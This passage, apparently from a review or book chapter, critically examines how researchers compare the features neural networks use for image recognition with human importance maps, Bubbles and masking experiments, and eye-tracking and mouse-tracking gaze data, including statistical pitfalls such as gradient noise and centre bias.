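The gradient shows which small changes to an image would alter a network's output most. In an ordinary network, these changes are often scattered over individual pixels and mean nothing to a person. Robust training makes the network less sensitive to such changes, so the gradient has to point to changes that people can see, such as a different ear or beak. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network and two clearly separate categories, the gradient points to the nearest image on the boundary between the categories.

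They interpret the high scores as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious correlations and better capture human strategies. That may be true, but the scores could also rise because the gradient maps became cleaner while the networks kept using the same parts of the image.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a gradient map consists of a meaningful pattern plus unrelated noise, and the pattern makes up a share $s$ of the variance, the noise multiplies the correlation with the human map by about $\sqrt{s}$. When half the variance is noise, the factor is 0.71, so a network that would score 54% with a clean map scores only 38%. Removing the noise would raise its score by 16 points without making the network any more human-like.

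The gradients of ordinary networks do seem quite noisy. When Serrurier and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, the effect on an ordinary ResNet50's output had almost no correlation with its gradient maps (0.004), compared with 0.240 for their own robust network. Scoring both networks with a method that does not use gradients, such as covering one part of the image at a time, could separate the two explanations. If the robust network still scored higher, cleaner gradients could not be the only reason.

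### Why accurate networks might score lower

**Shortcuts** are features that predict the right label in ImageNet without being part of the object, such as a typical background. Fel and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more accurate partly by exploiting them. Linsley and colleagues favour this explanation more strongly and mention background textures, global image statistics and labels in the picture. Their example maps show a vision transformer responding to watermarks. These examples show that some networks use shortcuts, but not that more accurate networks use them more. To test that, someone would have to remove the backgrounds and check whether the most accurate networks lose the most accuracy.

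Noisy labels could have a similar effect. If a photograph shows a desk, a lamp and a keyboard, a network can gain accuracy by learning which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. The clues it uses may be in parts of the image that no ClickMe player would mark. Measuring accuracy with multiple labels per image, as the 2025 survey did, removes the reward for guessing which object the label names, but it doesn't undo what the networks learned from single labels in training.

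**Accuracy above the human level** could explain why networks differ from people, since they might rely on useful evidence that people miss. Fel and colleagues raise this possibility, but they argue that ImageNet's labels are too noisy to tell whether such accuracy is a real achievement, and they consider shortcuts an equally likely explanation. The 2025 survey provides stronger evidence against it. Only four networks were more accurate than people, but scores began to fall with a ResNet50, so something else must explain most of the fall.

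**Noisier gradients** would lower the score even if networks used the same parts of the image as before. By the calculation above, noise could explain the whole gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNext if DenseNet121's maps were noise-free and two-thirds of the variance in ConvNext's maps were noise.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the fine-grained noise in gradients to steps that shrink the image inside the network, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. In the backward calculation, only the location of that value receives any gradient, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern also appeared in an untrained ResNet50, so it comes from the network's design rather than its training.

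These findings do not show that newer designs are noisier. Muzellec and colleagues found the same problem in VGG16, a 2014 network, and filtering out the noise helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks.

The 2022 survey also contains evidence that fine-grained noise is not the main cause of the trade-off. Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps reduced by factors of 4 and 16, and it remained. If the reduction averaged blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, it would have cut the variance of independent pixel noise by a factor of 256.

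But gradients can also be misleading on a larger scale. Muzellec and colleagues note that gradients often vanish when the output is close to its maximum. More accurate networks may be more confident and so be more affected by this, and a coarser map would not fix it.

The survey's result with attention rollout is also hard to reconcile with a simple decline. The ordinary vision transformer scores 28.7% with gradients but 60% with rollout, far above DenseNet121's 38%. The low scores of newer networks may therefore depend heavily on the use of gradients. This does not prove that the transformer is more human-like than DenseNet121, because rollout and gradients measure different things.

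The best evidence that something besides the gradients has changed comes from a measure that does not use gradients. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used the internal activity of 135 networks to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, and found a similar trade-off with accuracy. They attribute it more to training data and methods than to design, because networks with familiar designs made better predictions after training on human maps. Gradient noise cannot explain the decline in these predictions, but the decline in agreement with human maps may have a different cause.

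### The newest scores

In May 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues used ClickMe in an experiment that avoids a major weakness of the surveys. They kept the network design and the training images the same and varied only what the network learns to do. They trained networks at 11 settings of a mixing weight, from 0, where the network learns only to name the category (discriminative training), to 1, where it learns only which images are likely to occur (generative training).

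The score was highest when generative training had a weight of 0.3 and lower at both extremes. At 0, the attribution maps were diffuse and fragmented, while at 0.3 they concentrated on the parts that people mark. They lost focus again at higher weights. The design was constant, so the training goal alone can change the score.

Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision requires a balance between the two goals. But generative training acts directly on the gradients that the score later uses, because the network produces sample images during training by repeatedly following its own gradient. The question about robust networks therefore applies here too, since a moderate amount of generative training might improve the maps without changing which parts of the image the network uses to name the object.

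There appears to be no published ClickMe score for a large vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text. The 2025 survey included networks first trained on images with text, but tested them as ordinary classifiers after further training on ImageNet.

The closest recent results compare networks with people's eye movements rather than their judgements. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) tested four small captioning networks on 200 photographs and compared their attention weights with the gaze of 49 people. The networks reached 47% to 89% of the human ceiling. The paper also scored two large models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, as baselines.

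These percentages are much higher than the ClickMe scores mostly because the ceiling is lower. Christian and colleagues divide each network's correlation by the agreement between two individual people, which is only about 0.25 to 0.27 for gaze. Their best network's mean correlation with people's gaze in one of the two tasks is 0.24, which counts as 89%, while DenseNet121's mean correlation of 0.25 with the ClickMe maps counts as 38%.

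## Experiments that reveal only part of an image

Researchers can find out which parts of a picture people use, without asking them, by hiding most of it and checking whether people still recognise what it shows. The main reason for using this method, according to *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001), is that people have no conscious access to the information their vision relies on. A network can also take the same test, so researchers don't have to compute an attribution map.

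### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced the best-known version, with its small, soft-edged openings in random places. For each place in the image, researchers compute how often a person was right when that place was visible:

$$P(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{correct}}W_t(x)}{\sum_{t}W_t(x)}$$

Here $W_t(x)$ is how much of location $x$ the openings reveal on trial $t$. Suppose someone is right on 75% of all trials. If one eye of a face was visible on 200 trials and the person got 170 of them right, $P$ is 0.85 for that eye, so seeing it helps. If $P$ is 0.74 for a cheek, seeing the cheek makes little difference.

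Bonnar and colleagues used Bubbles on photographs of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. They divided 45 students into three groups, which had to name the person, judge the person's gender, or say whether the face was expressive. The experimenters adjusted the number of openings to keep accuracy at 75%. On average, students needed 33 openings for names, 20 for gender and 15 for expression.

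The groups relied on different parts of the same faces. At the finest level of detail, the eyes, mouth and chin mattered for naming the person, the eye on the left of the picture for judging gender, and the mouth for judging expression. Which features matter therefore depends on the question as well as the image. ClickMe players mark the parts that help to name a category, and people may use different parts to answer a different question.

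Bubbles needs so many trials because the proportion for each place is noisy. After $n$ appearances, the proportion for a place that makes no difference varies around 0.75 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/n}$. Telling 0.80 from 0.75 at the 1% significance level takes about 500 appearances, or about 5,000 trials if the openings show a tenth of the picture at a time.

The students did 1,000 trials each, or 45,000 in total. Bonnar and colleagues used only the second half, when the students were familiar with the task. The researchers could pool trials from different faces because eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place. Ordinary photographs do not line up, so each one needs its own trials. Covering ClickMe's 196,499 images would take about 177 million trials, at the 900 per image that Muzellec and colleagues needed.

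### Fragments can change what people do

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what a Bubbles map shows for a simple model of an observer. The observer has to tell two pictures apart, $I_X$ and $I_Y$, and does so by comparing what is visible with an internal template $T$. The expected map is

$$E[B]=u+v\;b*b*\big(T\cdot(I_X-I_Y)\big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are constants, $b$ is the shape of an opening, and $*$ stands for convolution, which here blurs the map twice. The template is multiplied by the difference between the pictures, so places where the pictures are identical leave no trace even if the observer gives them weight. All the faces in the experiment above had the same hairstyle. A student who paid attention to hair when judging gender would, by this formula, leave no sign of it in the map.

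Bubbles finds the parts of an image that help people answer correctly, while a gradient map shows the parts that can change a network's answer, toward or away from the correct one. If the same background misled both a person and a network, it could appear in the network's map but not be marked as helpful in the person's.

Murray and Gold's more serious objection is that people may behave differently when they see only fragments. Someone who normally recognises a face by its eyes will try to use the mouth if the openings show nothing else. The map will then include both the eyes and the mouth, even though the person ignores the mouth when the whole face is visible.

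Gosselin and Schyns had tried to rule this out with a control experiment. People recognised faces about as well from the helpful parts alone as from the whole face, and much worse from the unhelpful parts. But the result would be the same if people normally used only one or two of several helpful parts. Gosselin and Schyns also gave all the pictures the same total contrast, which made the helpful parts stand out more when they appeared alone.

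Murray and Gold tested their objection with figures in which four clipped discs suggest the corners of a square. People had to say whether the square looked fat or thin. An earlier study with intact figures in random noise had found that people use one or two whole vertical sides, including the parts where the edge is an illusion. When three students saw the figures through small openings, their strategies changed drastically. This shows that measuring behaviour is not automatically more accurate than asking people. It does not show that every Bubbles map is misleading, because recognising an object is a different task.

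### Minimal recognisable images

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of an image that people can still recognise. They repeatedly cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. The last version that people could still recognise is called a minimal recognisable image.

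Reducing a minimal image slightly further makes most people fail to recognise it. The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise the reduced version. The gap averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision systems of the time shown the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human recognition depends critically on features and processes that the models lacked.

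Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, replied that the comparison was unequal because human answers had determined the crops. The search stops where people begin to fail, so some drop in human accuracy is guaranteed. A network may fail earlier or later in the search, in which case its accuracy will change little at that point.

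A repeat of the search used BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches. Each step kept the crop or lower-resolution version that the network recognised best, and the search stopped when the network's probability for the right category fell below 0.5 for every smaller version. The network's average gap was 0.99 on the original photographs from the 2016 study. For a picture of glasses, the probability it gave the right category fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. An earlier study by other researchers had found the same asymmetry with the roles reversed, as people showed a small gap on crops that a machine had selected.

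The 0.99 does not mean that the network is more sensitive than people, because it is a change in one network's probability, and networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The human figure is a share of many people, who do not all fail at the same crop. BagNet33 also has an unusual design. Funke and colleagues chose it because it can handle images as small as 33 by 33 pixels.

People and the network can both recognise small crops, and both fail suddenly when the crops get smaller. The remaining difference is that they need different minimal pieces. This is still evidence of different strategies, but not of a human process that networks lack.

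*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2023) also searched for the networks' own minimal patches. It found that the features networks need span at most about 4% or 5% of the image, even in a dataset of sketches, which have little texture.

In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues extended the search to first-person videos of kitchen tasks such as pouring and peeling. They cut 36 short clips into smaller and smaller pieces and tested more than 3,000 people and a video network called Side4Video. People's accuracy fell sharply once a crop lost a crucial detail, such as a hand touching an object, while the network's declined gradually.

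These crops again came from human answers, so Funke and colleagues' objection applies to the difference in steepness. It is harder to explain in this way why the network sometimes became more confident when shown less of the scene. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also shuffled the frames. People coped well if the key details were still visible, while the shuffling often had little effect on the network, which suggests that it made little use of the order of events.

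### The 2022 masking experiment

Fel and colleagues used masking to test whether networks combine the important parts of an image as people do. They recruited 199 people online and took 200 photographs from Clicktionary, half of them of animals. They made versions of each photograph that showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels Clicktionary players had marked, revealing the most important pixels first, on a background of noise. Participants saw each photograph only once and had about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal, as in the test of the ClickMe maps.

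The test may have used fewer than 200 photographs. The supplement lists only ten categories, from border collies to school buses, and does not include the harder categories in Clicktionary's second set of 100 images, such as night snakes.

The networks received the same masked images. A network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of its 1,000 categories was an animal, even if it was the wrong animal. Plotting accuracy against the share of important pixels shown gives one curve for each network and one for the participants' pooled answers.

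People under time pressure make mistakes even on intact images, so Fel and colleagues expressed each observer's accuracy relative to its accuracy on intact images. They then measured the mean squared difference between the two curves. If $\tilde A(k)$ is the relative accuracy at masking level $k$ and there are $K$ levels,

$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\tilde A_{\text{human}}(k)-\tilde A_{\text{network}}(k)\big)^2$$

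The published score is $-\log D$, so a higher score means a closer match. Suppose people's relative accuracy is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at three levels and a network's is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, so their mean, $D$, is 0.02 and the score is 3.9 with a natural logarithm. The axis of the published plot runs from 3 to 8. A score of 3 corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the curves, and a score of 8 to a gap of about 2.

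Among networks without extra training on human maps, BagNet33 matched people most closely. As with the map scores, more accurate networks tended to match people less well.

BagNet33's result shows that a network can produce a curve similar to people's with a different method, since it ignores how patches are arranged, while people are sensitive to arrangement. Funke and colleagues give an example from another task, telling closed outlines from open ones. People were right 88% of the time and a retrained BagNet33 almost 90%, but the network often identified open outlines by a loose end on a short line, which did not require following the outline.

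The curves also average over all the photographs. Two observers could have identical curves and fail on entirely different images.

The choice of mask also affects the results, because the pixels always appeared in order of their importance to people. A network that relied on other parts of the image would receive its best evidence late, so its accuracy would rise slowly even if it combined evidence exactly as people do. Repeating the test with each network's own important parts revealed first would help to show whether the network relies on different parts or combines evidence differently. The noise may also reduce some networks' accuracy because the grey background is unfamiliar.

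### Where the features are and how an observer uses them

Fel and colleagues now had three scores for each network: one from ClickMe, one from Clicktionary and one from the masking experiment. The correlations across networks, without those trained on human maps, were as follows:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ClickMe maps and Clicktionary maps | 0.77 |
| ClickMe maps and masking | 0.51 |
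| Clicktionary maps and masking | 0.21 (not significant) |

The two map scores agree with each other better than either agrees with the masking score. One reason to expect this is that they share gradient maps. Another, which would apply even with perfect measurements, is that a map does not record how an observer combines the parts of the image it uses.

Imagine two observers who both recognise a hare by its ears and eyes. One needs to see either the ears or the eyes, while the other needs both. If each part matters equally to each observer, their importance maps can be identical, but masking tells them apart:

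| Visible parts | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ears only | Recognises the hare | Fails |
| Eyes only | Recognises the hare | Fails |
| Ears and eyes | Recognises the hare | Recognises the hare |

A high map score therefore does not show how a network turns the marked parts into an answer. A correlation of 0.51 means the ClickMe score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the masking score.

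The correlation of 0.21 does not show that the Clicktionary score is unrelated to masking. If the 84 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0 to 0.41 for this correlation and about 0.33 to 0.65 for the correlation of 0.51. Many of the networks are variants of the same design, so the true uncertainty is larger.

ClickMe may predict the masking score better than Clicktionary because its score averages over more photographs and so is less noisy. The task may also matter, as it did with the faces, because the parts that distinguish a border collie from other dogs may not be the ones that distinguish an animal from a truck.

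### Comparing individual mistakes

Error consistency is a stricter measure than the similarity of two curves. It is the extent to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected agreement is $c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and with an observed agreement of $c_{\text{obs}}$ the error consistency is

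$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) used this measure to compare people with ten networks at different viewing times. At every viewing time, the networks were less consistent with people than people were with one another, and shorter times did not narrow the gap. After seeing ordinary photographs for only 17 milliseconds, people agreed about which ones were difficult.

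The tight deadline in the 2022 experiment is a sensible precaution because most networks process an image in a single forward pass. But the 2026 result suggests that feedback is not the main reason people and networks make different mistakes.

### Recent tests with incomplete images

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 experiment with the newest networks. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large study, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They reduced pictures of everyday objects to broken outlines and showed 50 people between 12% and 100% of each outline's fragments for a fifth of a second, with 12 categories to choose from. They also tested 1,038 networks.

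They tested the networks in two ways. Where a network already had ImageNet categories, they translated its answers into the 12 categories of the experiment. They also trained a new final step on each network's internal activity, using 120 other fragmented images. The curves that they fitted to the results give these approximate accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

| Fragments shown | People | Networks' own answers | With a new final step |
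|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

People gained far more from additional fragments than the networks did. But the new final step roughly tripled the networks' accuracy, so their internal representations contained information about the objects that their original answers did not reflect. A masking test that scores only a network's answers can therefore underestimate the information in its internal representations.

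Across networks, the amount of training data correlated strongly with accuracy on the task (0.81). GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without extra training. This trend runs against the decline in map scores, but a network that is more accurate on broken outlines does not necessarily make the same mistakes as people. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that both people and networks did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the outline than when they were dots without a direction.

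*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed kinds of information, such as overall shape, instead of hiding parts of the image. It compared four people with four ResNet50 networks, and the two groups' accuracies differed significantly under every kind of removal. The statistical test paired each person with a network, although there is no natural way to pair them. This probably does not matter because the differences were so large, but four people are a small sample.

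Masking can also help compare the layers of a network. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* used earlier data from rats that had recognised objects through Bubbles masks, and trained classifiers on the activity of each layer of a VGG network. The masks barely affected the rats but greatly reduced the accuracy of most classifiers. Only those trained on the deepest layers did about as well as the rats.

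## Comparisons with where people look

Researchers can also learn how people use a picture by tracking their eye movements, without asking for their opinion. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they look directly at whatever they want to inspect. An eye tracker records where the eyes pause, called fixations, and researchers blur these points into a gaze map. They can compare this map with a network's attribution map, as they would a human importance map.

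Where people look can differ a lot from what they say is relevant. Someone may recognise a bus out of the corner of their eye and then spend two seconds reading the advertisement on its side. The advertisement would be bright in the gaze map, although they didn't need it to recognise the bus.

### Tracking the mouse instead of the eyes

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *SALICON*, put the price of a laboratory eye tracker at $30,000 to $80,000 and replaced it with a computer mouse. Their participants see a picture that is sharp at the cursor and more blurred further away, much like the eye's own view. At an angle $\theta$ from the cursor, the relative resolution is

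$$R(\theta)=\frac{2.5^\circ}{2.5^\circ+\theta}$$

so it drops to a half at 2.5 degrees, about 19 pixels on the screen, and to a fifth at 10 degrees. The only instruction is to move the cursor to anywhere they want to look. The Salicon collection contains mouse maps of 10,000 COCO photographs, each viewed by 60 people.

Jiang and colleagues checked the method on 700 photographs that already had eye-tracking data. They scored the maps by shuffled AUC, the probability that a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a place where people looked in other photographs. Random guessing would score 0.5. The mouse maps scored about 0.86, compared with about 0.89 for other people's eye movements.

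Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, were less satisfied with mouse tracking on the same photographs. When they predicted each participant from all the others, the shuffled AUC was 0.76 for eye tracking and 0.61 for mouse tracking. Eye-tracked viewers gave more attention to faces than to moving objects, while mouse users did the opposite. Tavakoli and colleagues consider mouse data acceptable for training gaze-prediction models but less reliable for evaluating them.

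They also report that mouse maps from 90 people predict gaze less well than eye-tracking data from 15. That comparison seems to favour the eye tracker, because its map is tested on fixations from the same 15 people whose data produced it.

### Marked parts and gaze barely agree

Linsley and colleagues compared Clicktionary's maps with three kinds of salience map:

| Compared with Clicktionary | Correlation |
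|---|---|
| Salicon mouse maps | 0.14 |
| Fixations predicted by DeepGaze II, a network | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Salience computed from low-level image features | 0.00 (not significant) |

The Salicon comparison used a third round of the game, with 12 players who agreed with one another at 0.85, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlation.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that the marked maps reflect processes partly different from those that guide eye movements. They point out that researchers usually measure salience while people look passively or search for something, whereas a Clicktionary teacher deliberately chooses features that will identify the object.

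The sparseness of the marked maps probably lowers these correlations too. Most pixels in a marked map have a value of zero, so they all tie for last place, while a gaze map can rank every pixel. If players marked a share $p$ of the pixels, the highest possible Spearman correlation with a map without ties is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

which is 0.52 when $p$ is a tenth. But ties cannot be the whole explanation. VGG16's relevance maps reached 0.33 against Clicktionary maps, and Linsley and colleagues tuned the low-level salience maps to be about as sparse as the marked ones.

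The choice of human measure therefore changes what a network is scored on. If a network's attribution maps matched the Salicon maps perfectly, they would correlate at 0.14 with the marked maps, and the network would look less human-like than VGG16.

### Centre bias

People look at the middle of pictures more than at the edges. Jiang and colleagues name three main causes: photographers put their subject in the middle, experimental setups favour it, and viewers look there as a strategy. In their own experiment, the cursor jumped to the centre whenever a new picture appeared.

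People tend to look near the middle of a photograph, so a map with a bright spot there can predict gaze well without using the picture. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by taking its comparison points from fixations in other photographs, which are just as central. Partial correlation is another way to correct for it, and could also remove the influence of the average ClickMe map.

### Sharpening a picture to answer a question

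Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied where people look to answer a question about a photograph. Participants saw a blurred photograph with a question, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed the places they wanted to sharpen. The blurred photograph gave them a rough idea of the scene from the start, unlike Clicktionary's blank canvas.

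Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. They then showed the partly sharpened pictures to new people and recorded how often these people answered correctly:

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, question, answer and original picture | 71.2% |

With the original pictures, the second group was right 80.0% of the time. Das and colleagues chose the version that showed people the answer but not the original picture. People who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. People who could see the original had to imagine what someone without it would need, which Das and colleagues describe as counterintuitive.

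The low accuracy of that version is a reason for caution about ClickMe, whose players also see the original, although their task is different.

The full collection covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs. Das and colleagues compared the validation maps with maps from two networks that answer questions about images. These networks have built-in attention, meaning they compute a weight for each part of the image and use it to produce the answer. The weights can serve as a map without an attribution method. One network, HieCoAtt, produces separate maps for the question's words, its phrases and the whole question.

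| Map | Rank correlation with people | On the reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.623 | |
| Judd salience model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed central spot | 0.458 | |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |

The Judd model predicts where people look when they have no task. Although it isn't given the question, its predictions agree with people's judgements almost twice as well as the best network's do. Even a fixed central spot does much better than the networks.

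To remove centre bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central spot. All the networks then did better than the Judd model, and the researchers conclude that the networks' attention matches people's better once centre bias is discounted. But this selection overcorrects, because it keeps only the cases in which people avoided the centre, where a central map is almost bound to score below zero.

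A partial correlation would be fairer. The Judd maps correlate at 0.877 with the central spot, so the averages give

$$\frac{0.497-0.458\times0.877}{\sqrt{(1-0.458^2)(1-0.877^2)}}\approx 0.22$$

The best network would score about 0.30 if its maps were unrelated to the central spot, but only 0.15 if their correlation with it were 0.3. Das and colleagues do not report that correlation, so it is unclear whether the network's maps or the salience model's match people's better on individual pictures.

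They also suggest that more accurate networks may be slightly more human-like, since HieCoAtt answers 62.1% of questions correctly and the Stacked Attention Network 58.9%. Two networks are too few to establish this, and one of HieCoAtt's three maps scores lower than the Stacked Attention Network's.

### Combining six human measures

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, reached a more favourable conclusion about networks. They took 25 photographs and combined six human measures, three of which came from existing eye-tracking data. The *Appendix* to their paper gives the reliability of each measure, after the Spearman–Brown correction:

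| Measure | What people did | Reliability | Correlation with the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rated how recognisable or informative small patches were | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Change detection | Said whether a dot on the picture had moved by 6 pixels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Location memory | Reproduced a dot's position from memory and passed it on | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gaze (three tasks) | Looked freely, searched for an object, or judged salience | 0.87–0.92 | 0.73–0.81 |

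In the memory task, each person's answer became the next person's dot, and after 20 people the dots had drifted towards landmarks in the scene.

Correlations between the six kinds of map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. Langlois and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the maps that captures the most shared variation. This combination captured 53.3% of the total variation.

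Of the several networks and attribution methods compared with this combined map, the best match was AlexNet, a simple design from 2012, with a correlation of 0.71. Its map came from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and was averaged over 30 noisy copies of the picture.

DenseNet121, the best network in the 2022 ClickMe survey, had a mean correlation of only 0.25 with the marked maps. The studies differ in several ways that favour the higher figure.

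**The human map** combines several tasks, which raises correlations. If all pairs of measures correlated equally, a shared component of 53.3% would imply a correlation of about 0.44 between any two. Suppose a network's maps correlate at 0.5 with each of the six. Their correlation with the average of all six is then

$$\frac{0.5\times\sqrt{6}}{\sqrt{1+5\times0.44}}\approx 0.68$$

The best maps had correlations between 0.36 and 0.65 with the individual measures, so averaging the measures could by itself produce a correlation close to 0.71. Langlois and colleagues doubt that reduced measurement noise explains the increase, since the individual measures are fairly reliable. But averaging also removes whatever is specific to one task, and the calculation includes both effects.

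For each network and attribution method, Langlois and colleagues chose the amount of blur that gave the highest correlation with people. The result was almost the same when they chose the blur on half of the pictures and tested it on the other half, so they did not overfit. Blurring can still raise a score by removing noise from the gradients.

Half of the human measures are gaze maps, and the correlations do not correct for centre bias, the general preference for looking at the middle of an image. Salience models without neural networks did about as well as the best networks. One of these models, GBVS, later turned out to produce maps almost the same as a central spot.

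As in earlier comparisons, the attribution method mattered most, explaining 35.9% of the variance in agreement with people, compared with 25.3% for the network's design and 1.5% for its training images. Average agreement was 0.51 for guided backpropagation, 0.38 for built-in attention and 0.27 for class activation methods. The low result for built-in attention fits what Das and colleagues found.

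Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the maps show useful parts of a picture. They used an attribution map to choose which half of each picture to hide, then showed the rest to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised more when the map belonged to that picture than when it came from another. People did better with AlexNet's guided backpropagation maps than with two kinds of class activation map from the same network.

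This is good evidence that the guided backpropagation maps highlight parts that people can use. It is weaker evidence about AlexNet, because all three kinds of map came from the same network. The maps from other pictures are also a weak control, since any map that covers the main object would probably beat them.

### Captioning networks and large vision-language models

The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues shows how much centre bias can affect a ranking. An eye tracker recorded people's gaze while they described pictures. Twenty-seven people described what someone in the picture was paying attention to (the social task), and 22 others described the whole scene.

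Each of the four captioning networks has an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which writes the caption word by word. Christian and colleagues combined two encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with two decoders, a transformer and an older recurrent design called an LSTM. The maps are the decoder's attention weights for 196 positions in the image, averaged over the words of the caption.

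An LSTM decoder produces one such map, but a transformer decoder produces 32, one per attention head. The researchers used four-fifths of the photographs to choose the head that best matched people, then tested it on the rest. They did the same for the large models, choosing among 784 heads in Molmo 7B-D and 128 in Qwen3.5 9B. Testing on separate photographs keeps a head that matched by chance from inflating the score. But a good match for one head in 784 shows only that some part of the model tracks where people look, and the model's captions may hardly depend on that part.

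The table gives scores as a percentage of the human ceiling, before and after a partial correlation removes the average gaze map of the other photographs:

| Map | Social, before | Social, after | Scene, before | Scene, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Convolutional + transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
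| Vision transformer + transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| GBVS salience | 76% | 20% | 92% | 21% |
| Strength of edges | 67% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Average gaze map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Before the correction, the average gaze map beats all four captioning networks in the scene task, and Molmo is roughly level with the best of them overall. After the correction, Molmo is clearly ahead in both tasks. The convolutional network with an LSTM scores below a simple measure of edges in the scene task. In the social task, outlines of the people in the photograph predict gaze better than any network.

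The LSTM decoders also spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 positions, while people's gaze is as concentrated as if it covered only 18 to 26. This difference doesn't lower the decoders' high scores, because rank correlation uses only the order of the weights. The transformer decoders' attention is more concentrated, but still much less so than people's gaze.

The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement with gaze, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. The decoders also differ in size and depth, so the type of decoder may not be the cause. When Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain scans, the encoder mattered but the decoder had no overall effect, so maps that agreed better with gaze did not necessarily predict the scans better.

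### Vision transformers that learn without labels

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) tested whether the way a network learns affects how well it matches human gaze. They trained 36 vision transformers on ImageNet, half with category labels and half with DINO, which uses no labels. In DINO, one copy of the network sees small and large crops of an image and learns to match the output of a second copy, which sees only the large crops.

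The human data came from 104 people who watched a 77-second video made of clips from films and television. Yamamoto and colleagues treated the brightest point of each head's attention map as that head's gaze. For every frame, they measured how far that point was from where each person was looking.

The networks trained with DINO were much closer to human gaze than those trained with labels. In the 12-layer DINO networks, the five best heads were about as close to typical human gaze as adults without autism were. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but that does not prove they are equally close, and the researchers chose the best heads using the same video they used for the comparison. DINO's advantage over training with labels is more convincing, because they chose heads the same way for both.

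A second dataset, with 63 adults and 200 clips, gave similar results for films with human actors. The match was worse for cartoons and worse still for nature films.

Faces explain much of this pattern. In the layers that matched people best, Yamamoto and colleagues sorted 144 attention heads into 24 that focus on faces, 92 that cover whole figures and 28 that favour the background. The face heads were closest to human gaze, but they focused on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. They also picked out the odd one in arrays of simple shapes, so they are not just face detectors.

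In one six-second clip of two boys talking, people's gaze switched between the boys four times, while the face heads mostly stayed on the boy on the right. The networks process each frame separately, so they have no information about whose mouth is moving.

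## People judging the network's own features

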